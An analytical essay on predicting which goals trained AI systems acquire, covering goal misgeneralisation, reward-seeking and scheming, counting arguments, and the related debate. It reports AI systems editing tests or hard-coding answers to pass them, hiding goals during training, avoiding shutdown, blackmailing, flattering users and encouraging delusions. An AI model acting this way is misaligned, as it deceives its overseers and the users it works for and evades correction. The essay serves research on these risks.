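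The model makes a fairly definite prediction about behaviour in training. Whatever training selects for most strongly, an AI with any of these motives will do it, and that includes cheating if cheating earns more reward. The model also implies that the motive developers intend is at a disadvantage wherever the reward departs from what they want. Suppose, purely for illustration, that honest work starts with 90% of the influence over an agent's behaviour and a pattern of cheating has 10%, and that each round of training multiplies the cheating pattern's relative weight by 1.1. After 50 rounds, cheating has about 93% of the influence. (A neural network doesn't keep a tidy population of rival patterns, so this is only a rough picture.)

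But if two patterns lead to the same actions, selection multiplies their weights equally, so their ratio doesn't change. This is true of a fitness-seeker and a schemer that both earn every available reward. We can predict from selection that one of them is likely to win, but not which one.

### What selection leaves to inductive bias

When several motives would succeed equally well in training, Mallen says that implicit priors, which are roughly inductive bias, determine which one the AI learns. He thinks simplicity may favour fitness-seekers and schemers over kludges, because a single goal applies in every situation and so training reinforces it more often. Schemers need an extra step of reasoning, roughly "seek reward only because it serves my long-term goal". If that step never changes what the AI does in training, it might fade, leaving a fitness-seeker.

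One commenter doubts that simplicity helps reward-seeking much. Wanting a high score barely helps an agent work out how to repair a program, so a reward-seeker still has to learn nearly everything that a kludge does. Its simpler goal may save only a small part of the learning.

Another source of bias is the text a language model learns from before reinforcement learning. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that this stage teaches the network to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. If they are right, forecasters should ask which character would most naturally produce the rewarded behaviour, and that character might be fairly ordinary and decent. In a less comforting example from *Training Natural Schemers* (2026), reinforcement learning that did not reward scheming still amplified the model's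 existing tendency to comply less when unmonitored.

Forecasters can sometimes predict what an AI will do without knowing which goal it learned, if most of the goals it might have learned would lead to the same action. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) defines the "training-compatible goal set" as all the goals consistent with the rewards an agent received in training. It assumes that the agent learns one of these goals, then proves, in its own mathematical setting, that an agent facing a new choice about whether to shut down is likely to avoid shutdown. The accuracy of such a prediction depends on the assumption about how likely each goal is.

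### A coding agent and a faulty test

Suppose developers train an agent to write and repair software. They give it a request and a set of automatic tests, and it earns a reward of 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) calls such a reward faithful only when passing the tests corresponds to doing what the task really required. Tests can fail at this by rejecting good solutions or accepting bad ones.

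Suppose a user asks for a function that checks whether a number is prime, but one of the tests wrongly requires it to classify 7 as not prime. An agent cannot both give the user what they asked for and pass that test. Until a conflict like this arises, the following motives could all lead to the same correct code.

| What the agent wants | With the faulty test | If it learns that a reviewer will score honesty and ignore the tests | If developers truthfully offer it high reward for misbehaving, and it will lose its place in deployment |
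|---|---|---|---|
| To do what the user intends | Writes correct code and reports the test | Does the same | Refuses |
| To make tests pass (a kludge) | Gives the wrong answer for 7 | Probably still gives the wrong answer | Hard to say, as no habit covers the case |
| Reward on the current task | Gives the wrong answer for 7 | Reports the test | Accepts |
| Influence in deployment | Does what it expects training and developers to favour | Reports the test | Refuses |
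| Long-term power | Does what it expects training and developers to favour | Reports the test | Refuses |

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured behaviour in conflicts like the one with the number 7. They altered the tests for tasks from two existing programming benchmarks so that the tests contradicted the instructions. An agent could then pass only by violating the instructions, which it had been told to put first. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the time on realistic tasks involving several files, when a single test had been changed, but only 2.9% of the time on short self-contained problems. Some agents edited the tests, and others wrote code that detected a particular test and returned the answer it required.

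An agent that passes such a test has not acted as the user intended, but we can't tell from the pass which of the other motives it had. Cheating also depended heavily on the prompt's wording. In one version of the short problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions and 1% under strict ones that told it to stop and report flawed tests. This is evidence against an unconditional drive to pass tests. However, an agent that cared only about its score might also obey strict instructions if it took them as a sign of how it would be scored.

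To find reward-seekers, researchers therefore need to change what an agent expects to earn reward while keeping the task the same. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, did this at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents. In one set, the automatic grader that scores the model's work rewarded a certain style of code while users preferred the opposite. In the other set, the preferences were reversed. If *R* is how often a copy uses the style, the measure is

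*R*(grader favours it, users oppose it) − *R*(grader opposes it, users favour it)

A positive result means that the model follows the grader's preferences over users' preferences. These preferences need to conflict because a helpful model that has read only about the grader's taste might assume that users share it. The researchers taught the preferences through training documents because a capable model might recognise a preference stated in the prompt as a test.

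They applied the method to saved copies from the training of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, before any safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish the job only by breaking the promise. A copy from late in training broke it 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewards finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and 9% of the time after reading that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants finished tasks. For a copy from early in training, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training, much as the behavioural selection model predicts.

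Højmark and colleagues also tested whether cheating comes from a narrow habit or a broader interest in reward. An agent could learn to mark difficult tests as ones to skip, a narrow habit of the kind that makes up a kludge. Redwood Research had trained two models that tampered with test files to earn reward. In one, the average shift towards the grader's preferred coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 in the original model. In the other, it was 15 points, compared with 2. The documents never mentioned the tricks the models had learned, so the larger shifts suggest that training on one kind of cheating made the models more responsive to graders in general.

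The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. On some tasks the trend was weak or uncertain. The method also can't distinguish an agent that wants reward for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else, since both do what the grader rewards.

For that problem, Mallen suggests an "honest test", the offer in the last column of the table. Developers might give an AI full control over its own training inside a sealed environment and tell it truthfully what they are doing. An AI that cares only about reward on the current task should set its reward to the maximum, even though the developers will then not deploy it. An AI that wants influence should hold back, but so should one that shares the user's aims, which makes the most dangerous motives in the table the hardest to tell apart from the intended one. Mallen admits that an AI may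 not believe the offer, particularly if developers have trained earlier versions against such tests.

An agent that learned to prioritise passing tests over helping users is a case of goal misgeneralisation only if every test in its training accurately measured the intended behaviour. If some tests rewarded cheating, the training signal was flawed. Mallen says this is often the case with fitness-seekers. Fitness-seekers may do better in training than an agent with the intended goal.

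### How widely an agent seeks reward

The 2026 paper *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* further divides reward-seekers by which rewards they want. An episode is a stretch of actions that share a reward. An AI might want reward only for its current episode, or for every copy of itself in every episode. The wider goal is more dangerous because it would give copies a reason to cooperate and to hide their aims from developers.

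The text that models learn from may favour the wider goal of reward for all of a model's copies, since people usually refer to an AI by its model name and not as one conversation among millions. Reinforcement learning can favour a narrower goal when episodes affect each other. Suppose developers reward a model, in a separate episode, for confessing that it cheated on an earlier task. A model that wants reward for all its copies might not confess, so that nobody fixes the loophole, and would miss that reward. Training would then either narrow its goal or teach it to hide the goal until later. This pressure is weak in current training because episodes are mostly isolated from each other.

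The essay gives tentative odds for AIs in the near future, assuming they seek reward at all: 55% that they seek reward for the current episode, 25% that they seek reward more widely and hide this during training to protect the goal, and 20% that they seek it more widely without hiding it. These odds are judgements, not measurements, but they show how specific a forecast can be when it starts from the training process. An alien trying to predict human goals from evolution would probably have had to consider more possibilities.

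Redwood Research's *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?* considers rewards from people or AIs other than the developers. Someone might promise, for example, that in the distant future they will reinforce what an AI does today. Developers control their own rewards fairly tightly, but they can't stop others from making competing offers. A forecaster would then have to know about those offers as well as the training.

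An unintended drive may cause trouble only in some settings. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares such drives to hunger, which people can now satisfy cheaply. A drive becomes dangerous when the AI's best way to satisfy it is to escape its developers' control. Two AIs with the same drive could therefore behave very differently, depending on what their developers offer them.

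Mallen regrets not saying more about reflection in the original account, an omission Oliver Habryka pointed out. An AI that thinks at length about its goals may revise them, and Mallen says such reflection might turn out to be the main cause of AI motives. He notes that much of human motivation comes from culture rather than selection in the ancestral environment. He expects something similar once AIs can work coherently for long periods and pass on what they have learned to other copies. Forecasts based on training should therefore be most accurate soon after deployment, before an AI has accumulated much memory or advice from other AIs.

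## What a prediction without specifics claims, and how it could be tested

People who base forecasts on an AI's training name particular motives, such as a desire for reward. Yudkowsky and Soares mostly don't, and predict only that the AI's goal will not be the intended one. It can be reasonable to be confident of that without knowing what the goal will be, but the confidence needs separate justification.

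### Twenty possible goals

As a made-up example, suppose twenty goals fit an AI's training data, the developers intended one of them, and the AI ends up with exactly one. A forecaster gives the intended goal a probability of 10% and divides the other 90% equally among the nineteen unintended goals, so each gets about 4.7%. She thinks the AI is 90% likely to acquire an unintended goal, but her best guess about which one has less than a 5% chance of being right.

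Two other forecasters look at the same twenty goals. Ben gives the intended goal the same probability as Ana does but puts 70% on one wrong goal, perhaps because he has studied what the training rewarded. Cara puts 95% on the intended goal and divides the rest equally among the others.

| | Intended goal | Likeliest wrong goal | Each other wrong goal | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 90% |
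| Ben | 10% | 70% | 1.1% | 90% |
| Cara | 95% | 0.26% | 0.26% | 5% |

If *p*₀ is the probability of the intended goal and *p*₁ to *p*₁₉ are those of the wrong ones, the chance of failure is 1 − *p*₀, and the chance of naming the failure correctly beforehand is the largest of *p*₁ to *p*₁₉. The second number can't exceed the first, but otherwise we can't infer much about one from the other. Ana and Ben think failure is equally likely, but only Ben can say what it will look like. Ana and Cara are equally ignorant of its form, since if they were told that the AI had a wrong goal, each would have a 1 in 19 chance of guessing which one. Yet Ana thinks failure is 18 times as likely as Cara does.

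So not knowing what form a failure would take does not by itself make failure likely. Someone who argues that nobody knows what an AI will want, and that it will therefore want the wrong thing, still has to explain why *p*₀ is low.

### Many drives at once

Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to have many drives, not one goal, and this can make failure likely even if each drive will probably turn out well. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an AI needs thirty drives to come out as intended, and that each has an independent 5% chance of going wrong. The chance of at least one failure is

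1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.79

or 79%. Anyone who picks out one drive and predicts that it will fail is still wrong 95% of the time.

This argument gives a reason to expect failure, but its result depends heavily on its inputs. If each drive had a 0.5% chance of going wrong, the total chance of failure would be only 14%. If the drives always succeeded or failed together, it would be 5%. Research on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a language model harmful in many other ways, gives some reason to think that good and bad behaviours are linked. Yudkowsky and Soares are unconvinced. In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, part of their book's online supplement, they say that a language model switches easily between personas, and that what matters is the machinery that chooses the persona.

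The argument also assumes that one bad drive out of thirty would matter. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence with almost every human value except a preference for novelty, and argue that the outcome would not necessarily be good. They also warn that an AI which acts nicely 95% of the time need not be 95% nice. The assumption is plausible for a system that decides how the whole future goes, but less so for a chatbot, which would only be rather dull without a preference for novelty.

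### The counting argument

One reason Yudkowsky and Soares give for a low *p*₀ is that three uncertain links connect what developers intend to what a powerful AI does. Another common reason is the number of goals that could fit the training data. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says that an AI may steer towards something other than its training target "because there are many ways to perform well in training". If many goals fit the data and only one is intended, the AI seems unlikely to learn the intended one.

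Joe Carlsmith, a researcher on AI risk, made a related argument about schemers. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal and still earn high reward, whereas a non-schemer's goal has to be fairly specific. In that sense there are "more" schemers, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce one.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reject this reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), an essay for the AI Optimists blog. They point out that the same argument would prove that neural networks can't learn. In an experiment they cite, researchers trained a network to add two numbers of up to four digits, using only 992 of the 100 million possible problems. If training chose at random among all the functions that get those 992 right, the network's answer to any other problem would be a random pick from the 19,999 possible sums. It would be correct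 about once in 20,000 tries, far less often than actual networks are.

Training avoids the bad solutions even though they exist. In another experiment that Belrose and Pope describe, researchers deliberately looked for networks that fit the training data almost perfectly but failed on new data. They found many, which scored below 53% on a test where guessing would get 50%. A network trained in the ordinary way on the same data scored 98.5%, although some of the bad networks had parameters quite similar to that network's. Ordinary training must therefore have a strong inductive bias towards solutions that generalise, and a simple count of possible solutions doesn't account for that bias.

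Counting arguments have also misled people about AI in the other direction. In *Counting arguments and AI*, segyges discusses a claimed proof that no system can feasibly learn human-like intelligence from data. The proof relies on the roughly 10²⁷⁰ situations that could arise in a fifteen-minute conversation. segyges replies that the problems people want to solve are not random, and that methods that work on one often work on others.

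### What to count

A count also depends on how we divide up the possibilities. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a 2026 forum post, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. An equilateral triangle has its corners on a circle, and a chord, a straight line joining two points on the circle, is drawn at random. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle?

If we choose the chord's two endpoints at random, the answer is 1/3. If we choose a random radius and a random point along it, then draw the chord through that point perpendicular to the radius, the answer is 1/2. If we choose the chord's midpoint at random from the whole disc, the answer is 1/4. The answers differ because each method spreads probability evenly over a different set of possibilities.

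The twenty goals have the same problem. Someone who knew nothing else about them might give each an equal chance, which makes failure 95% likely. If they grouped the nineteen wrong goals together as "something else", failure would be 50% likely, and if they split the wrong goals into 999 narrower ones, it would be 99.9% likely, even though they would know no more about the AI.

Defenders of counting reply that we should count programs, weighted in some sensible way, instead of functions. Steven Byrnes, commenting on Belrose and Pope's essay, argues that counting then amounts to the same thing as favouring simplicity. Suppose every program is 16 bits long. A rule that needs only 4 of those bits leaves 12 free, so 2¹², or 4,096, programs carry it out, while only 16 programs carry out a rule that needs 12 bits. Counting programs therefore favours simple rules, and correctly predicts that a network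 will learn addition instead of memorising examples.

Byrnes thinks this better count still favours other goals over the intended one, because the specification "the goal is helpfulness" is longer than "the goal is" followed by whatever random bits happen to be in memory. He also argues that an AI that understood its training could have almost any underlying goal and still give the right answers, because doing so would help it pursue that goal later. The training data would then rule out hardly any goals. He agrees that counting provides negligible evidence if we assume that AIs won't scheme like this.

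Another commenter objected that once the possibilities have different weights, the conclusion depends mainly on those weights rather than on how many possibilities there are. If a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, almost every possible value for its bias is wrong, yet we can be confident that the true value is close to 0.6. The commenter also mentioned a video game agent that learned to run to the right because the coin it was supposed to collect was always at the right-hand end. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed this. Countless strange goals still fitted the new data, but the agent didn't learn any of them.

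These successes are limited evidence about goals. New addition problems are much like the old ones. Belrose and Pope also cite research in which performance in training predicted performance very well on test data that looked fairly different, but an AI with new powers may face a much larger change. Belrose and Pope say it is an open question which of the behaviours in an AI's training data will dominate in an unfamiliar situation, and this is close to asking what form a failure would take.

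They also go too far in the other direction when they conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. Refuting an argument for a high probability doesn't establish a low one, so this figure has to rest on their separate claims about inductive bias, which they present only briefly. One is that networks prefer functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, while a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically on seeing a subtle sign that it could escape. Even if this is right, it is little evidence against an AI openly and steadily pursuing the wrong goal.

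*Counting arguments in AI safety* is more moderate and accepts that counting provides some evidence. The post's discussion compares goals to legs. Of the DNA sequences that would produce a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse, probably only a tiny fraction would give it legs, yet selection produces legs quite easily. The author thinks nobody knows how easily a training process could do the same for "don't kill us". A commenter who defends counting gave a random superintelligent network an almost infinitesimal chance of being friendly. Using numbers made up on the spot, the commenter raised that chance to about 20% for a system first trained on existing data, and to perhaps 50% after further training. Even in this defence of counting, the estimate depends almost entirely on the details of training.

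A low *p*₀ therefore needs support from facts about how developers train AI systems. The faulty rewards in the behavioural selection model are one example, because they would put the intended goal at a disadvantage regardless of how many other goals exist.

### The charge that nothing could refute the theory

If the evidence has to come from actual AI systems, the theory should make predictions about them. Barnett and colleagues think it doesn't. They ask Yudkowsky and Soares for a theory supported by evidence, not for an unfriendly superintelligence, and they argue that a theory of deep learning is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes no testable predictions about systems earlier than superintelligence.

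Their main complaints are that Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee the rise of language models or how easily developers would get such capable models to behave in a friendly way, that they said afterwards their theory had always allowed for both, and that they dismiss good behaviour as uninformative. In their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers repeatedly trained chatbots to sound friendly, so a chatbot's saying it is friendly provides little evidence about what is inside it.

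Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting a co-worker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The co-worker could have many motives, including a plan to poison everybody, but such a plan is implausible without specific evidence. The comparison is a fair warning against treating every possible motive as likely. But we trust the co-worker mostly because we know a great deal about people, who very rarely poison their co-workers. We have much less experience with AI systems, and almost none with systems as powerful as those Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind.

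*Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, which responds to the essay, agrees that predictions of catastrophe need a theory supported by evidence. Its author is also wary of assigning high probabilities to doom because pessimists give very different arguments from one another. But a reader of Barnett and colleagues' essay replied that many arguments about AI risk have to be logical, because some dangerous behaviours won't appear until systems are very capable. The reader also complained that when researchers do demonstrate such behaviour, people dismiss the demonstration as artificial.

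S.K., who wrote a point-by-point reply to the essay, makes a similar point about the lack of AIs caught plotting to kill everyone. No model known at the time could have survived without humans or taken over the world, so a model that tried would have gained nothing. We might therefore see no such plots even if the theory is true. Their absence is very weak evidence for or against the theory, because rival theories also predict it.

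### Six kinds of misbehaviour

Yudkowsky and Soares offer some evidence in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which lists six kinds of AI misbehaviour, all from about 2025. They think these fit their theory of "alien drives" better than the idea that it is easy to make AIs nice.

| System | What happened | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | An early version lied about its goals, faked legal documents, left itself secret notes and tried to write self-spreading malware; the list also includes blackmail | Outside testers used prompts that invited such reasoning; Anthropic said the final version was roughly in line with other models |
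| Models from several companies | In a test, nine out of ten were willing to kill a person to avoid an update | Anthropic invented the scenario |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet | It faked success on programming tasks by returning the answers the tests expected, or by changing the tests | Anthropic reported this itself, as occasional; one user said the model apologised and then cheated again less visibly |
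| xAI's Grok | It made antisemitic statements and called itself "MechaHitler" | Its instructions allegedly told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT | It flattered users to an extreme degree | This followed an update |
| Several chatbots | They encouraged users' delusions, in some cases through psychosis and suicide attempts | Some users were probably already vulnerable |

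Yudkowsky and Soares give the most weight to the last of these. ChatGPT encouraged psychotic people's delusions in long conversations, even though it would say that doing so is harmful when asked in the abstract. They take this as early evidence that an AI can know what friendliness requires without acting on it. They admit they can only speculate about the cause. The model may lose access to this knowledge many hours into a conversation, or it may be pursuing something other than friendliness, such as a particular kind of user satisfaction.

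Yudkowsky and Soares chose the cases on the list because they were worrying, so the list can't be used to estimate how often AIs misbehave. Barnett and colleagues point out that such behaviour is rare among the enormous number of ordinary conversations. Yudkowsky and Soares also say that Claude appears more often than its rivals partly because only Anthropic was setting up the relevant tests.

Some of the cases aren't clear examples of goal misgeneralisation either. S.K. says that the reward behind ChatGPT's flattery was biased towards flattering users, which went against OpenAI's published rules for its models. In that case the training signal was at fault, and it may also have been at fault when models cheated on programming tests.

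### Alien or human

Barnett and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion, that the six cases support a theory of human drives better than a theory of alien ones. They call all of the behaviours "distinctly human" and note that Hitler was a real person and a violent antisemite. People also blackmail, cheat, flatter, and kill to save themselves.

S.K. disagrees about Grok. People can be antisemitic, but almost no ordinary person would start playing a robotic Hitler after being told not to avoid politically incorrect claims. The employee who wrote that instruction wanted to change the model's politics and was not trying to break its safeguards. The two sides are partly describing different things, because the content of the behaviour was familiar but its trigger was strange.

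S.K. gives a better example outside the list of six. GPT-4o, a version of ChatGPT, developed a persona obsessed with spirals and told users to post messages about it on Reddit. S.K. sees a related tendency in two Claude models, and says that people have struggled to explain it. In the same part of their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares add that conversations between language models can turn into very strange gibberish, and that one Claude model playing Minecraft repeatedly walled other players into small boxes to "protect" them. These behaviours are harder to match with a common human motive, though an odd habit is not yet a goal that an AI would sacrifice a lot to pursue.

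In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith gives a reason to expect the human reading to be at least partly right. Current AIs begin by learning from a vast amount of human writing, which plausibly gives them many human-like representations, and they have to understand "helpfulness" and "honesty" at a very early stage. But human-looking behaviour isn't enough to show what produced it. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point about friendliness, and it ought to apply to villainy as well.

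Whether AIs end up with alien preferences or human drives matters less for safety than the dispute over it suggests. One reader of Barnett and colleagues' essay called alien preferences a red herring, since a single superintelligent human with selfish aims could also cause a disaster. S.K. adds that if AIs have human drives, aligning them could be as hard as stopping the Germans from endorsing Nazism. Carlsmith argues that developers needn't give an AI long-term goals that would be safe to pursue to the limit. He thinks they should aim for an AI that follows instructions safely, and that this leaves much more room for error in its other motives.

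It matters more for prediction. If AIs mostly go wrong in human ways, people could have used the long record of human vices to list blackmail, cheating and flattery before anyone observed them in AIs. They would still have to predict which vice would appear in which system. If the spirals are more typical, a list of human vices would help little.

### How much a forecaster gains from a failure

We can now compare the six cases with the forecasts of Ana, Ben and Cara. Suppose we initially think each forecaster is equally likely to have the right probabilities, and researchers then find out which of the twenty goals an AI acquired. By Bayes' rule, we should multiply our confidence in each forecaster by the probability she or he gave to what happened, then rescale the results so that they add up to 100%.

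| What researchers find | Confidence in Ana | Confidence in Ben | Confidence in Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| The AI failed, but in an unknown way | 49% | 49% | 3% |
| It has the wrong goal that Ben named | 6% | 93% | 0.4% |
| It has some other particular wrong goal | 78% | 18% | 4% |
| It has the intended goal | 9% | 9% | 83% |

If the AI turns out to have the goal Ben named, our confidence in Ana falls from 33% to 6%, even though she was right to expect failure. This is because she gave that goal a probability of 4.7%, while Ben gave it 70%. Her probability was still 18 times Cara's, so the failure supports the general claim over optimism, but it supports Ben's specific theory much more. Ana gains on both rivals only if the AI fails in a way that nobody specifically predicted.

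This affects how much credit Yudkowsky and Soares should get for the six cases. Flattery and cheating were among the most foreseeable. Another reader of Barnett and colleagues' essay traced the problem back to *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a target but did not penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. The reader concluded that forecasting such behaviour later shows familiarity with the field, not special insight. The spiral persona is better evidence that the form can't be foreseen, provided nobody had a theory that predicted it.

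Ana's position is also easy to refute in this example, because she would lose most of her credibility if the AI had the intended goal. In practice, researchers can only infer an AI's goal from its behaviour, which makes the general claim hard to test. For example, some Claude models have resisted attempts to make them harmful. In *Doesn't the Claude chatbot show signs of being aligned?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say this isn't strong evidence that the models care about harmlessness, because a model that cared about some brittle proxy for harmlessness would resist too.

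That is true, but misbehaviour can count in favour of a theory only if good behaviour in the same test counts against it. Suppose someone is 50% confident that AIs have alien drives, and expects a set of unusual tests to reveal misbehaviour with probability 90% if they do and 60% if they don't. Seeing misbehaviour should raise this person's confidence to 60%, and seeing none should lower it to 20%. If Claude had readily agreed to become harmful, Yudkowsky and Soares could reasonably have added that to their list, so its resistance has to count at least a little against their theory.

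### Observations for and against

The general claim is that AIs will probably acquire unintended goals and that nobody can say which ones. Evidence can support either part without supporting the other.

| Observation | Is failure likely? | Is its form unforeseeable? |
|---|---|---|
| Systems with accurate training signals often pursue unintended goals competently in new conditions | For | Neutral |
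| Systems keep the intended goal through large changes, including when they believe nobody is watching | Against | Neutral |
| As systems gain abilities and options, departures from the intended goal become rarer | Against | Neutral |
| Forecasters who know only the training setup correctly name the unintended goal | For | Against |
| Small changes to the training lead to a different unintended goal each time | For | For |
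| Developers remove one unintended goal, and another that nobody had listed appears | For | For |
| A system cheats in the way that its training rewarded | Little bearing, as the signal was at fault | Against |
| A chatbot says that it is friendly | Almost no bearing | No bearing |

Most of these tests are possible with current systems, so the general claim is falsifiable in principle. The tests work only if forecasters write down their probabilities before seeing the results, including the probability that nothing goes wrong. Otherwise a pessimist can count any odd behaviour as a successful prediction, and an optimist can describe any failure as something people had always known about.

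None of the tests involves a system that could overpower its developers. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that lessons from language models will transfer directly to superintelligence, since such a system might modify itself or come from a very different kind of algorithm. If they are right, today's good results and the six worrying cases are both weaker evidence about superintelligence, because they come from the same language models.

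## What experiments on AI systems show about foreseeing the form

Researchers have trained many AI systems that generalised in unintended ways, but they have rarely asked anyone to write down a forecast beforehand. To judge how foreseeable each failure was, we have to look at who chose the training setup, what they expected, and which parts of the result surprised them.

### The coin at the end of the level

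The first demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation with neural networks used simple video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, which has randomly generated levels full of enemies and obstacles. The only reward comes from collecting a coin, and during training the coin was always next to a wall at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent still dodged the hazards but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

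Counting coins understates this failure, because an agent that ignores the coin still runs into it in many levels. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The standard agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues then trained several agents, each with the coin moved to a random place in a different share of the training levels. Moving it in 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and moving it more often helped further. An agent could therefore learn to go for the coin, but the original agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the end.

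"Go to the end of the level" could still mean either running right or reaching the wall where the coin used to be. To test this, the researchers let the agent pass through the wall. It reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time. But training had also produced a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come, and its estimates were highest just before the wall, so the same training run had produced two different proxies. Someone who had guessed "the end of the level" would have been right about the class of goal but couldn't have said whether the agent would stop at the wall.

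### Corners, keys and shields

Langosco and colleagues also ran the maze experiment that Pope cites, in which a simulated mouse kept going to the corner where the cheese had always been. In another version, they placed the cheese at random within a region around that corner and gradually enlarged the region. With larger regions, the mouse found cheese elsewhere in the maze more often. But it continued to use location as a guide until the region was quite large, even though location no longer predicted the cheese perfectly. In CoinRun, by contrast, a few exceptions had made a big difference, and the researchers found the maze result somewhat surprising.

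Another maze contained keys and locked chests. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. The researchers then tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to collect the keys shown in its inventory, at the top right of the screen.

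Matthew Barnett proposed the keys and chests in 2019, and Evan Hubinger proposed the maze with the fixed cheese in 2020, before anyone had run either experiment. In each case the designers built in a proxy that would earn high reward during training, and the agents mostly learned it. The experiments are therefore good evidence that correct rewards can produce the wrong goal, but weak evidence that nobody can predict which wrong goal, though I doubt anyone would have predicted that agents would chase the inventory.

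Most of the examples from Shah and colleagues have the same limitation. In one, an agent collected apples for reward while monsters chased it, and it could pick up shields that destroyed a monster on contact. Monsters were around for nearly all of each 25-step training game, so shields were almost always useful. In test games of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters early on, then kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. An agent trained on games of 100 steps had seen what happens after the monsters are gone and didn't make this mistake.

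The shield collector gathered more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on the full 200 steps, but it did not ignore apples. Shah and colleagues describe a spectrum of goals that fit its training, from "always prefer shields" to "prefer shields while there are monsters", and place the agent somewhere in the middle. A forecaster could have predicted from the length of the training games that the agent would overvalue shields, but not by how much.

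Shah and colleagues did not design the agent that followed an "anti-expert" around the coloured spheres to fail. They describe it as found "in the wild", since other researchers had built it for a different purpose. It is therefore better evidence than the coin or the shields about whether people can foresee the form of misgeneralisation, but there are few cases like it.

### Colour, shape and luck

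Langosco and colleagues ran one experiment whose setup did not so obviously favour either outcome. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had apparently learned to look for yellow things rather than lines.

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) found that this explanation was incomplete. The researchers built a simpler maze that took about 40 minutes to train on instead of 40 hours, and trained more than 1,000 agents. Within each experiment they changed only the random seed, a number that sets the network's starting parameters and the mazes it trains on. Most of their first 100 agents also preferred the yellow gem to a red line. When they made the line green, many of the same agents preferred the line,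 while others still went for the gem.

The reason seems to be how computers store images. The network receives each picture as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow appears in both the red and green grids. An agent can therefore find a yellow line by checking either grid. If it learned to check the green one, it will go for a green line, and an observer may think it cares about shape. When the researchers removed the background patterns and offered a red line and a green line, roughly as many agents preferred red as green, and many had no strong preference.

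Ramanauskas and Şimşek worked this out after seeing the results, then used it to predict that agents that preferred green lines to red ones would also prefer the yellow gem to a red line. They did, but the relationship was looser than the researchers expected and explained only 56% of the variation between agents. There were also a few oddities in a separate batch of 512 agents trained to reach a white line. For example, one capable agent was the only one of the 512 that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

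These mazes are the clearest evidence that the form of a failure can depend on luck. Someone who knew how the images were stored could have listed the likely candidates in advance, but could not have told from the training setup which one a particular agent would learn. However, the mazes are very simple and their colours are unusually pure. What a network learns may be less arbitrary when it has to recognise real objects.

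### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

Language models can also pick up rules that nobody intended. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher ten examples of a dialogue in which a computer asks for the values of two unknown variables and then does a sum. Gopher was instructed to give the answer once all the values were known, but when the sum had no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering.

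A much stranger result came in 2025, when Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In these examples, an assistant answered programming requests with code that contained security flaws and did not warn the user. A revised account appeared in *Nature* in January 2026. According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of unrelated test questions, compared with 0% for the original model. For example, it said that AI should enslave humanity.

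Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. It is not strictly goal misgeneralisation, because the training signal favoured insecure code and so was not correct. It still matters for predicting the form of a failure, because the training examples contained only code and the misbehaviour spread far beyond it. It also differs from a jailbreak, a trick that gets a model to ignore its safety training. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that the fine-tuned models can still refuse directly harmful requests.

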